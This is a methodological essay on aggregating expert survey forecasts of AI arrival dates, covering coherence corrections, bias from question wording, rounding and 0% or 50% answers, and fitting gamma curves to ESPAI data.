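Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended projection from one person to a panel whose members judge different but related events. Their coherent approximation principle looks for the coherent probabilities p that minimise

Σ (p(E) − a(i, E))²

where a(i, E) is expert i's answer for event E, and the sum runs over every answer that anyone gave. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the idea behind it as "minimal mutilation". With many combined events, the calculation can become too large even for a computer. Arrival dates are easy by comparison, because the main rule is that the probabilities can't fall.

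If everyone answers the same questions and the average answers are already coherent, the principle returns those averages. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for HLMI put the chance, on average, at 18% within 10 years, 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40 years. These averages are coherent because they rise over time, so the principle would leave them unchanged even if individual respondents contradicted themselves.

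Repairing each expert's answers before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of arrival by an earlier date and 15% by a later one, while another gives 10% and 30%. Their averages are 15% and 22.5%, which need no repair. If the analyst first changes the contradictory pair to 17.5% and 17.5%, the averages become 13.75% and 23.75%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds that the order makes no difference when the measure of distance suits the method of averaging. Squared distance suits the ordinary average when the rule is, for example, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It doesn't suit the average for arrival dates, because enforcing the rule against falling probabilities changes only the answers of people who break it.

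The principle changes the forecast when it combines HLMI (every task) with FAOL (every occupation). Among people who gave probabilities in 2023, the mean for year 20 was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If FAOL can't come later than HLMI, the nearest coherent answer gives both the same probability. With equal numbers of answers, that probability would be 23.5%. But 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and only 774 answered the FAOL question. If both groups were split evenly between the formats, the pooled figure is 27.7%. If the survey software had instead assigned three people to FAOL for every one it assigned to HLMI, the figure would be 17.9%.

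So the forecast would depend on how the survey team divided its sample, which has nothing to do with when AI will arrive. Counting every answer equally makes sense if the answers differ because of noise, since a larger group then has a more reliable average, but it makes little sense if the wording has shifted a whole group's answers. Predd and colleagues note that applying the principle gives the most likely set of beliefs if each answer is a coherent belief plus random noise. They describe the principle as a special case of the model that Lindley, Tversky and Brown proposed.

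### Estimating the belief behind the answers

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory can be used to show that opinions are inconsistent but not which of them to give up, although people feel surer of some than of others. Lindley and colleagues responded with a model in which a fallible subject states probabilities and a coherent investigator treats them as data. One person can play both roles by answering quickly at first and then going over the answers with pencil and paper.

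In the internal approach, the investigator estimates the coherent probabilities that the subject would have stated without error. Suppose the subject gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. The second answer implies a 70% chance of happening, so the two answers are 0.41 and 0.85 in log-odds. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.63, or 65%. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the 60% answer alone is compatible with beliefs between about 50% and 69%, while using both answers narrows the range to between about 59% and 71%.

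In the external approach, the investigator wants to know whether the event will happen and uses the subject's statements as evidence. The same two answers then lead to a probability of 77%. Lindley and colleagues imagined an investigator who starts at 50% and thinks highly of the subject, expecting the subject's log-odds to be around 1 if the event will happen and around −1 if it won't. Such a subject knows more than their cautious answers convey, so the investigator ends up further from 50% than the subject does.

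An investigator who trusts AI forecasters less would draw a weaker conclusion. Suppose the investigator starts at 30% for HLMI within 20 years. They expect a typical researcher to say about 50% if HLMI will arrive by then and about 27% if it won't, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds in both cases. An answer of 50% would then raise the investigator's probability to 41%. If the investigator thinks researchers would give the same answers whether or not HLMI will arrive by then, the probability stays at 30%.

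A decision-maker ultimately needs the external approach, but it requires judging how well researchers' opinions predict the future, and nobody has a record of HLMI forecasts to base that judgement on. The internal approach requires only judging how people's answers differ from their beliefs.

The internal approach can also combine direct and indirect answers. In the earlier example about investment in AI, the respondent's indirect answers (60% for continued growth, then 50% with it and 10% without it for HLMI by 2040) implied 34%, but the direct answer was 20%. If all four answers have independent errors of the same size, the error variance of the indirect figure is

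0.6² + 0.4² + (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.68

times that of a single answer. The indirect figure therefore deserves about 1.5 times the weight of the direct one, and the reconciled estimate is 28%. Lindley and colleagues call this extending the conversation. They recommend it even when nobody cares about the extra events, because each new route to the answer can cancel some of the error in the others.

### Two wordings of one question

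To apply the model to a survey, we need to add the effect of the wording:

stated log-odds = true log-odds + bias of the wording + noise

In the 2023 round, the median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 30%. In log-odds, these are 0 and −0.85. If both figures are equally noisy and neither wording is biased, the best estimate is their average, −0.42, or about 40%. If the 50% figure has twice the noise variance, it gets half the weight of the 30% figure, and the estimate falls to about 36%.

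Noise is too small to explain the gap of 0.85 in log-odds between the two formats' medians. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for year 20 ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.1 in log-odds. About 850 people answered in each format, so noise would typically shift the median by only about 0.09. If answers in the other format varied as much, the gap is nearly seven times the typical error in the difference between the medians. The two formats must therefore have different biases, but many pairs of biases fit the data equally well.

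| True median belief for year 20 | Bias of asking for years | Bias of asking for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.85 |
| About 40% | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| 30% | +0.85 | 0 |
| 10% | +2.20 | +1.35 |

The biases differ by 0.85 in every row, and we can learn only that difference from the two medians. Surveying a million people would measure it more precisely but would not help us choose between the rows. ESPAI's published forecast averages the curves from the two formats, which in effect assumes that the biases from their wording roughly cancel out. That is a reasonable default for someone with no reason to trust either format more, but it is not based on the respondents' answers.

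The analyst has to choose the row based on a prior opinion about the wordings. Suppose an analyst thinks that each format has an independent bias, as likely to make forecasts too early as too late, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Two such biases would typically differ by about 0.85, which is the gap in the data. The estimate is still 40%, but the 95% range is 22% to 60%, compared with 37% to 43% when counting only the noise from sampling respondents. An analyst who suspects that both formats make forecasts too early, by 0.5 on average, would estimate 28% from the same data.

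This makes it easy for analysts to find what they expected. Someone who thinks HLMI is close will tend to find it natural to ask for years, while someone who thinks it is distant may prefer to ask for probabilities. The decision theorist Simon French raised a related issue with Lindley and colleagues, suggesting that an investigator's opinion of a subject may depend on the investigator's own view of the event. Analysts can guard against this by writing down how biased they think each wording is before they see the answers.

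Adding more wordings helps only if their biases are independent and centred on zero. With eight such wordings, if each bias had a standard deviation of 0.6 and their average also came to 40%, the 95% range would shrink to between 30% and 50%. But one team would probably write all eight for the same respondents, and averaging would not remove any bias they share.

A question with a known answer could separate the biases of the two formats. For example, a survey could describe a machine that picks a future year at random, with a 40% chance of picking one within the next 20 years, and then ask half the respondents for years and half for probabilities. If the first group's answers implied a 48% chance within 20 years and the second group's implied 39%, asking for years would be the more biased format, at least for this question. The analyst would still have to assume that people make the same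 errors about AI, where they have to form a belief as well as report it.

### What repeated answers would add

With many experts, the model needs another layer. The usual version is

y(i, k) = θ(i) + b(k) + e(i, k)

where y is expert i's stated log-odds under wording k, θ is the expert's true log-odds, b is the bias of the wording and e is noise. The experts' true beliefs vary around a group average with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because it estimates the individual experts and the group together.

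ESPAI gets one answer per expert to each timing question, so it can't separate disagreement from noise. The variance of the answers for year 20 is about 4.3, which is the sum of the variance from disagreement (τ²) and the variance from noise (σ²). The same total could come from experts who hold very different beliefs and report them accurately, or from experts who hold similar beliefs and report them badly.

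Asking the same people again would separate error from real disagreement. Suppose the difference between a person's answers a few months apart has a standard deviation of 0.7. The variance of that difference is 0.49. Both answers contain error, so the error variance σ² is half of that, about 0.25, and almost all of the total variance of 4.3 is real disagreement. The model would then adjust an expert who says 5%, in a group centred on 30%, only to about 6%. If the standard deviation of the difference were 2, σ² would be 2, nearly half of the total. The model would then move the same expert's estimate to 12%, because a very low answer would be more likely to be partly due to error. The middle 70% of true beliefs would run from roughly 8% to 67%, compared with 4% to 75% for the answers.

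These adjustments hardly affect the group's median, but noise can shift its mean. If someone believes 2%, an error of 1 in log-odds produces an answer of either 5.3% or 0.7%. The two average 3%, so even errors that balance in log-odds make the event look more likely on average. The misread cases in Costello and Watts's account also pull low probabilities upwards, but through a different mechanism. Errors in log-odds may explain a small part of the difference between FAOL's median of 2% and mean of 12.3% for year 20.

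Asking each person in both formats would take far fewer people than splitting the sample, because a person's own belief cancels out when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. If σ² is 0.25 and the format affects everyone equally, about 50 people answering both ways would measure the format gap as precisely as 1,700 people answering one way each. If the format affects people differently, the survey would need more respondents, but it would also show who is affected. For example, half the respondents might be consistent and the other half might shift by twice the average. This design would still measure only the difference between the two formats' biases.

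### Are the errors independent and equally large?

Repeated answers reduce noise substantially only if their errors are close to independent. Lindley and colleagues doubted that they usually are, because people remember their earlier thoughts and responses. If the errors in two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 90% of that of a single answer, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Lindley and colleagues found that correlation usually has little effect on the reconciled probability but a large effect on how precise it appears.

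The estimated probability can change a lot when the errors are both correlated and unequal. Take the answers of 50% and 30% again, with twice as much error variance in the 50%, but now let the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best estimate is 27%, which is lower than both answers. The answers share most of their error, and the shared error affects the 50% more strongly, so the 50% being higher suggests that the shared error was upwards and that both answers are probably too high. Lindley and colleagues mention an alternative method that requires the estimate to lie between the two answers. That method is safer when the correlation is a guess, as it would be for AI timelines.

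The errors are also unlikely to be equally large. Lindley and colleagues preferred log-odds because an error of fixed size on that scale is smaller in percentage points near 0% and 100%. In their example about a future energy crisis, both scales gave 67% because all the answers were between 50% and 80%. The choice of scale matters much more for the gap between tasks and occupations, where reconciling the medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL with equal weights gives 16% on the probability scale and 9% in log-odds.

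An analyst can ask the expert how large the errors might be. Lindley and colleagues had someone estimate the probabilities that they would eventually die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural one. The answers added up to 83%. If the errors were equal, each answer would have to rise by 3.4 percentage points to bring the total to 100%. The person also gave a range for each probability, and an analyst can use these ranges to correct the vaguer answers more. Lindley and colleagues consider a probability precise if further thought would not change it. For example, someone would keep their probability that a coin lands heads, but might revise their probability that a drawing pin lands on its head.

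A timelines survey could ask for the same kind of range. If an expert gives 30% for HLMI with a range of 25% to 35%, but 2% for FAOL with a range of 0.1% to 20%, the FAOL answer should move because the expert is less sure of it. But people who are wrong about a probability can also be wrong about how sure they are of it, and a range can't reveal a bias the expert doesn't know about.

### Is there a stable belief to recover?

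Treating inconsistent answers as noisy measurements assumes that researchers have a true belief, which the errors distort. If they instead make up answers on the spot based on the question's wording, the 40% between the two formats is only an average of improvised numbers.

Lindley and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, asking why we should assume that a coherent investigator exists if people are fallible. They reply that unless someone is coherent, every correction would itself need correcting, and that a person who answers carelessly may still be able to find and fix the inconsistencies on reflection. On this view, the expert's true belief is the one they would settle on after thinking it through, even if they didn't hold it before the survey.

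This reply makes the question testable. An experiment could give a random half of the respondents the years format first and the other half the probability format first. Each person would then answer the other format, see what the two sets of answers imply and think about why they differ. If people who started at 50% and people who started at 30% both end up near 38%, they have a considered belief that doesn't depend on the starting point. If they end at 47% and 33%, much of the effect of the wording remains after reflection, and a single true belief is a poor description of these experts. Asking the same question repeatedly can't distinguish these cases, because someone could reliably say 50% to one question and 30% to the other for years.

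Researchers face a similar problem when they try to find out what AI systems believe. Some train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a probability for a statement from a language model's internal activity. They penalise the probe if the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to 100%. Hess and Levine propose using many probes, rephrasings and related statements, and measuring how far the results are from coherence. If the results are nearly coherent, we might say the model has a belief. If not, the model may have no belief about the matter, or the probes may have missed it.

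The proposal concerns statements in general rather than arrival dates, but it could be adapted to forecasts by language models. A model can answer the same question a thousand times in separate conversations without access to its earlier answers, which removes one reason for correlated errors. A bias in the training data would still affect every answer.

The external approach doesn't require the expert to have a true belief. Lindley and colleagues point out that the investigator can directly judge how likely each answer would be if the event were coming and if it weren't. An improvised answer can still be useful evidence if researchers improvise earlier dates when AI is closer. To find out whether they do, analysts need forecasts they can compare with outcomes.

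## What do round numbers, 0% and 100% tell us?

The models of noisy answers treat a stated 30% as a belief plus a random error, but part of the error comes from rounding, which isn't random. A researcher who believes 33% may write 30%, and would write 30% again next month. Rounding can hide a real difference, since experts who believe 26% and 34% may both write 30%. It can also make nearly equal beliefs look far apart. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, imagine two people who put their chances of living past 75 at 37% and 38% and round to the nearest multiple of 25%. The first reports 25% and the second reports 50%.

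Most stated probabilities are round numbers. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10 and another 25% were other multiples of 5. Members of the public round more. In the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a long-running survey of older Americans, fewer than 2% of answers about the chance of living to 75 were not multiples of 5.

### From a pattern of answers to a range

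A single answer of 30% doesn't show how coarsely the person rounds, but their other answers give a clue. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, applied this idea to the HRS. If all of a person's answers are multiples of 10, and at least one isn't 0, 50 or 100, they assume the person rounds to the nearest 10. An answer of 30% then means anything from 25% to 35%. If the person had also answered 35% to another question, Manski and Molinari would assume rounding to the nearest 5, and the 30% would mean 27.5% to 32.5%.

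The analyst then works with the ranges instead of the answers. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 5%, 30% and 50% for the same year. The first rounds to the nearest 5, the second rounds to the nearest 10, and the third uses only 0, 50 and 100, so the third expert's belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The average answer is 28%, but the average belief could be as low as 17.5% (the average of 2.5, 25 and 25) or as high as 39% (the average of 7.5, 35 and 75). The median belief is between 25% and 35%. Surveying more people who round in the same way wouldn't narrow these bounds, because the analyst assumes nothing about where in its range each belief lies.

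Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari later applied the method to seven waves of the HRS, with an average of 107 answers per person. They found that people's rounding habits are fairly stable. When they sorted respondents into seven categories by how coarsely each person rounded, about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse.

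Giustinelli and colleagues therefore judge rounding in the tails (below 25% and above 75%) separately from rounding in the centre. In their example, a person answers 5%, 30%, 60% and 85% to four questions about personal finances. Under the 2010 rule, we would assume the person rounded every answer to the nearest 5. Under the newer rule, we assume this only for the answers in the tails, so the 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5%, while the 30% becomes 25% to 35%.

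The newer rule also requires at least two fine answers before treating someone as rounding finely. This errs toward a range that is too wide, which only makes the result vaguer, because one that is too narrow may exclude what the person believes.

A rough version of the method could be applied to ESPAI's data. Each person who answered the fixed-years questions on occupations gave 15 probabilities, three for each of four jobs and three for FAOL (every occupation). In the HRS, people with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, so AI researchers probably round less than the typical HRS respondent.

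### One expert's 0%, 5% and 50%

Suppose an expert gives FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 50% within 50. The table shows the beliefs that would lead to these answers.

| Rounding | Year 10 (answer 0%) | Year 20 (answer 5%) | Year 50 (answer 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0–0.5% | 4.5–5.5% | 49.5–50.5% |
| Nearest 5 | 0–2.5% | 2.5–7.5% | 47.5–52.5% |
| Nearest 10 | 0–5% | no belief fits | 45–55% |
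| Nearest 5 in the tails, 10 in the centre | 0–2.5% | 2.5–7.5% | 45–55% |

The 5% rules out rounding to the nearest 10 throughout. Someone who did that would have written 0% or 10% for year 20.

If the expert rounds to the nearest 1, the curve must rise by at least 4 points between years 10 and 20. If they round to the nearest 5, the curve could rise from 2.4% to 2.6% or from 0% to 7.5%. So answers that seem to imply a 5% chance in the second decade are also compatible with almost no chance.

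The 50% date is also less certain than it looks. Under the last row of the table, a straight line from year 20 through year 50 reaches 50% somewhere between years 47 and 54. Without the straight line, there is no latest date, because an expert who believes 45% for year 50 may assign the remaining 55% to "never".

### The zeros on full automation

At least half of those who gave probabilities for FAOL within 10 years in 2023 answered 0%. Taken literally, that answer means no evidence could change their minds, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. By contrast, someone who believed 0.4% would move to 29% after seeing evidence 100 times more likely if FAOL were coming than if it were not. Few researchers can mean a literal 0% for a technology their own field is working on, so most of the zeros are probably small probabilities rounded down.

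How precisely we can interpret a 0% or 100% depends on how finely the person rounded their other answers. If they wrote 1% or 2% elsewhere, a 0% probably means less than 0.5%. If their finest answers were 5% and 15%, it could mean up to 2.5%, and if they used only multiples of 10, up to 5%. The median belief for year 10 is therefore between 0% and 5%, assuming that nobody in the lower half rounds more coarsely than that. The difference between a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 2,000 chance matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for full automation within a decade.

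Rounding could explain the gap between the medians for HLMI (every task) and FAOL at year 10, but not the gap between the averages. The medians are 10% and 0%, which could both come from a belief of 5% if people round to the nearest 10. Adamczewski gives an average of 6.0% for FAOL, and since answers of 0% can only be too low, the average belief is between 3.5% and 11%. The average answer for HLMI was 18.3%, so the average belief is at least 13%. By year 20 the medians are 30% and 2%, which are also too far apart for rounding to explain.

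Answers of 100% need the same care. More than a quarter of those who gave a probability for retail salespeople said there was a 100% chance that automating the job would be feasible within 50 years. A literal 100% would rule out a war or other disaster that stopped progress for decades, and only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. If these respondents rounded to the nearest 5%, their actual probability could be anything from 97.5% up.

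### When 50% means "no idea"

An answer of 50% may be a rounded 47%, or it may not be a probability. Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, had found suspiciously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. It disappeared when the survey offered a scale with explicit options. ESPAI's respondents typed numbers into text boxes, the format that produced the excess.

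In the 2014 HRS, 18% of respondents gave a 50% chance that the stock market would fall by a fifth within a year. Many of them probably didn't know how likely this was, though some may have been very pessimistic.

Experts who write 50% because they have no idea can distort a group's median date. Suppose 10 out of 100 experts do this when asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years. Of the other 90, 49 give less than 50% and 41 give more. The median of all 100 answers is 50%, so the median date appears to be 40 years away, although most of the people with an opinion think HLMI will probably take longer. If the 90 had split the other way, the median would still be 50%, and 40 years would be later than the median date of those with an opinion.

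The effect on an average is different. If those 10 people write 50% for every year, the group's average reaches 50% in the same year as the average of the 90 informed respondents. But it reaches 10% when their average is only 5.6%, so the chance of early arrival looks too high.

The average answer for FAOL within 10 years was 6.0%, so at most 12% of respondents could have written 50%, and only if everyone else wrote 0%. Even a smaller share could raise the average considerably. If 5% of respondents wrote 50% because they had no idea, the average among the rest was 3.7%.

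Analysts disagree about what to do with the 50s. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked at redistributing the excess 50s over other probabilities. Spreading them in proportion to everyone else's answers has the same effect as deleting them, and both assume that people without a view would have answered like people with one. Gouret (2015) warns in *What can we learn from the fifties?* that taking the 50s at face value biases the group's figures, but that deleting them can throw away real information.

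It is better to ask experts what they mean by 50%. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people judged their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, then said whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. An AI survey could add the same question after any answer of 50%.

### Round years and lopsided errors

The fixed-probabilities format avoids the "fifty-fifty" problem because the survey supplies the 50%, but people round the years instead. Adamczewski lists the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the years given for HLMI and FAOL. Of these 18 numbers, 16 are multiples of 5, and the only ones above 100 are 200 and 500.

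People seem to choose from numbers that get further apart as the dates get later. If someone considers only 20, 50 and 100 years, they will write 50 for any belief from 35 to 75 years. The date they believe could be up to 15 years earlier than their answer or up to 25 years later. A two-year difference in belief, from 74 to 76 years, would change the answer from 50 to 100.

Rounding could explain why the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in this format but 30% among people who gave probabilities, but only if the beliefs behind both medians were near the edge of their rounding ranges, in the direction that closes the gap. For example, if people round to the nearest 10 years or 10 percentage points, their beliefs could be 50% in 25 years and 35% in 20 years, which are compatible.

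The averaged curves are harder to reconcile. They reached 50% after 17 years when people gave years, and after 34 when they gave probabilities. If everyone who gave years had rounded down by the full 5 years, correcting for this would move the 17 to 22. If everyone who gave probabilities had also rounded down by the full 5 points, the 34 would move to about 29, because their average rose by about one point a year. Even in this extreme case, a gap of about 7 years remains.

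Unlike the noise in the log-odds model, rounding error depends on the belief. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5 turns 2% into 0% but 3% into 5%. The error is also one-sided at the ends of the scale, where an answer of 0% can only be too low and 100% only too high. If experts' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 4%, their average belief is 2%, but if they all round to the nearest 10, their average answer is 0%, whether the survey includes 100 experts or 10,000.

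Asking people twice doesn't reveal rounding error either. An expert who believes 33% but writes 30% both times appears to have made no error, so a study of repeated answers would overestimate their precision.

### What rounding costs in accuracy

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasters use only a few round numbers. It used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored. The forecasts came from 1,832 people, who gave probabilities between 2011 and 2015 for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

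Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%. They compared the Brier scores before and after this rounding. Forecasts on the same question are related, so the researchers averaged the scores within each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

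| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The 1.9% could be due to chance, although the median loss of 1.2% was statistically significant. The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their scores before rounding were so low. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.005, more than 12 times as much, but both scores are excellent.

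Rounding to the nearest 10% is finer than using seven bins, so it should lose less accuracy. If a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 37% likely happen 37% of the time, rounding adds the square of the rounding error to their expected Brier score. For errors of up to 5 percentage points, that is at most 0.0025 and about 0.0008 on average, compared with an average score of 0.153 in the tournament. By this measure, AI researchers lose very little accuracy by writing 30% instead of 33%.

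When Friedman and colleagues replaced forecasts below about 14% with 7%, and made the matching change at the top of the scale, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% for forecasters as a whole but got 32% worse for superforecasters. So the superforecasters' extreme forecasts contained real information, while many of the other forecasters' were too extreme. ESPAI selects people for publishing research, not for forecasting skill, which is a reason to be wary of taking their answers of 0% literally.

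The evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI timelines, though. The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before the question closed, and nobody knows whether people can make equally fine distinctions about events decades away. The Brier score also gives forecasts of 0.01% and 1% almost the same score, so it can't show what is lost by rounding both to zero.

### Why 0% and 100% break log-odds methods

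In log-odds, 0% is minus infinity and 100% is plus infinity. A single 0% therefore makes the average log-odds minus infinity, unless another answer is 100%, in which case the average is undefined. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gave 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. In the tournament, 19% of forecasts were 0% or 100%.

Analysts usually replace 0% with a small number. Friedman and colleagues used 1%, and 99% in place of 100%, when they checked their results with the logarithmic score. The choice of number can determine the answer. For example, if an expert gives FAOL within 10 years a 0% chance in one survey and 5% in another a few months later, and an analyst averages the two in log-odds, the result depends on which number replaced the 0%.

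| Replacement for 0% | Estimated belief |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The estimate varies tenfold, although the expert's answers haven't changed. Replacing every 0% with the same number also assumes that everyone who wrote 0% believes the same thing, and if that number is 1%, they count the same as people who wrote 1%. Analysts also have to choose a value when they cap extreme answers before combining experts' answers.

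Deleting the zeros avoids the infinity but assumes that the people who wrote them would otherwise have answered like everyone else. For FAOL within 10 years, it would remove at least half of the respondents, who are also the most sceptical. Averaging ordinary probabilities also avoids the infinity and gives 2.5% for the expert with two answers, but it treats 0.01% and 0.1% as practically equal.

The interval method is more careful. The analyst records the 0% as "below 0.5%", or below 2.5% for someone who rounds to the nearest 5, and the statistical model calculates the probability of an answer in that range. This uses the answer without inventing an exact number. But the analyst still has to assume how beliefs are distributed below the cutoff, and when more than half of the answers are there, that assumption largely determines the estimate.

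A follow-up question would provide some of the missing information. Manski and Molinari suggest probing respondents to learn how much they round and why, and Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people give a range if they don't have an exact probability in mind. When people won't state their exact income, the HRS asks whether it is above or below a series of thresholds. An AI survey could similarly follow an answer of 0% by asking whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000. The threshold might influence the answer, as the examples in the "1 in X" experiment may have done, so the survey should randomly assign respondents to different thresholds.

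## How do surveys turn each expert's three answers into one curve for the group?

ESPAI's best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI (every task) by 2047. The survey team got this date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Both steps involve choices, some of which hide conflicts between answers by merging them into one curve.

The team needs curves to average the answers. One respondent gives the probability at 20 years and another gives the year when the probability reaches 50%, so their answers may share neither a year nor a probability. The team also needs curves to compare survey rounds, because "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 round and by 2033 in the next.

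### Fitting a gamma curve

ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k controls how slowly it starts to rise. When k is a whole number, the formula describes the total wait for k random events that happen in sequence, with an average wait of θ years for each. One could defend the gamma distribution by arguing that AI needs a certain number of breakthroughs, but Adamczewski points out that earlier analyses never justified the choice.

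A computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. The fit is often close. For example, among respondents who gave years for HLMI in 2023, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.69 and θ = 14.6 passes through the last two points and gives 9% for year 5, close to the stated 10%.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't match every set of three answers. Suppose an expert says 5 years for 10%, 10 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. Only one gamma curve passes through the first two points, and it reaches 90% after 17.6 years, not 100. The expert may reasonably think that current methods will probably succeed within a decade or so, but that if they fail, finding others will take many decades. These answers are coherent, yet the fit has to treat at least one of them as partly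 wrong. Reconciliation also overrides answers, but it does so based on a judgement about how people make errors, while this method treats whatever the gamma curve can't match as error.

### Squared error against log loss

Which answer the fit sacrifices depends on the loss function, the formula that measures how far a curve is from the answers. ESPAI's analyses used the squared error,

L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

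where pᵢ is the probability the expert stated and qᵢ is the curve's value at the same point. For the expert with the long tail, the best curve by this measure passes through the first two answers and ignores the third. At year 100, it puts the odds of arrival at about 30 trillion to 1, although the expert said 9 to 1. The squared error is only 0.01, because a curve can't go above 100% and so can't overshoot a stated 90% by more than 10 points. Missing the 50% answer could cost up to 0.25.

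In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to fit two well and miss the third badly. The badly missed point was always the 10% or the 90%, never the 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, a 777-fold increase in the odds, from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

He argues that log loss is the right measure:

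L = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Log loss, like log-odds, treats a small change near 0% or 100% as a large change in belief. Turning that respondent's 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning a 50% into 60% under squared error, but as bad as turning a 50% into 91% under log loss.

The table shows what each measure does to the expert with the long tail.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 100 |
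|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve with the least squared error | 10% | 50% | almost exactly 100% |
| Gamma curve with the least log loss | 21% | 33% | 92% |

Log loss fits this expert's answer for year 100 more closely but fits the other two less closely. It moves the expert's 50% date from 10 years to about 20, so squared error is better for someone who only wants that date. The main problem is that the gamma curve has the wrong shape for this expert, which no loss function can fix.

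### Curves that pass through every answer

Adamczewski therefore used what he calls flexible distributions, which draw a smooth curve exactly through all of an expert's points. The method is proprietary, though he published the fitted curves. He also tried other standard distributions, including the three-parameter generalised gamma. In his tests, even that couldn't match every set of three points, though he has no proof that it can't.

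He estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, but switching to log loss or to flexible curves barely changed the group's average curve. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Simple arithmetic partly explains how individual errors affect the group curve. If 15% of the curves are 10 points too high in some year, the average is 1.5 points too high. Near its middle, the HLMI curve rises by about a point a year, so the 50% date shifts by a year or two. An error that multiplies one person's odds by 777 still adds at most 10 points to that person's probability, and only the change in probability affects the average.

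The fit may matter more in smaller surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also fitted gamma curves by least squares, but took the median of the curves instead of the mean. Their hardest scenario was a single broadly capable AI system that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening within 50 years, but the median curve reached 50% after 56 years. The two figures would have matched if every curve had passed through its expert's 50% answer, so the extra six years seem to come from the fit, unless the figures are based on slightly different respondents.

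The stability of the average is also little evidence about years beyond the last one in the question. The fixed-years question on FAOL (every occupation) stops at 50 years, which was 2073 for the 2023 round. The median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve close to these points reaches 50% after about 160 years, or around 2180, but a respondent who gave these answers would have said nothing about any year after 2073. They might expect full automation soon afterwards or never.

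At least 15% of respondents to this question gave 0% for year 50. If someone gave 0% for all three answers, every curve that starts to rise after 2073 fits perfectly, so the answers can't determine which one to choose. For half of the sample, the late part of the FAOL curve therefore depends mostly on how the software extends a curve past its last point. A 50% date of 2116 falls within this part.

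### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Once each expert has a curve, ESPAI takes the ordinary average of the probabilities for each year. An analyst could also take the median probability, or the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging in log-odds. If two experts give probabilities of 10% and 60% for some year and a third gives a very low one, the average is just over 23% and the median is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds approaches zero as the third expert's probability does.

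| Third expert's probability | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0.01% | 23.3% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 23.3% | 10% | 0% |

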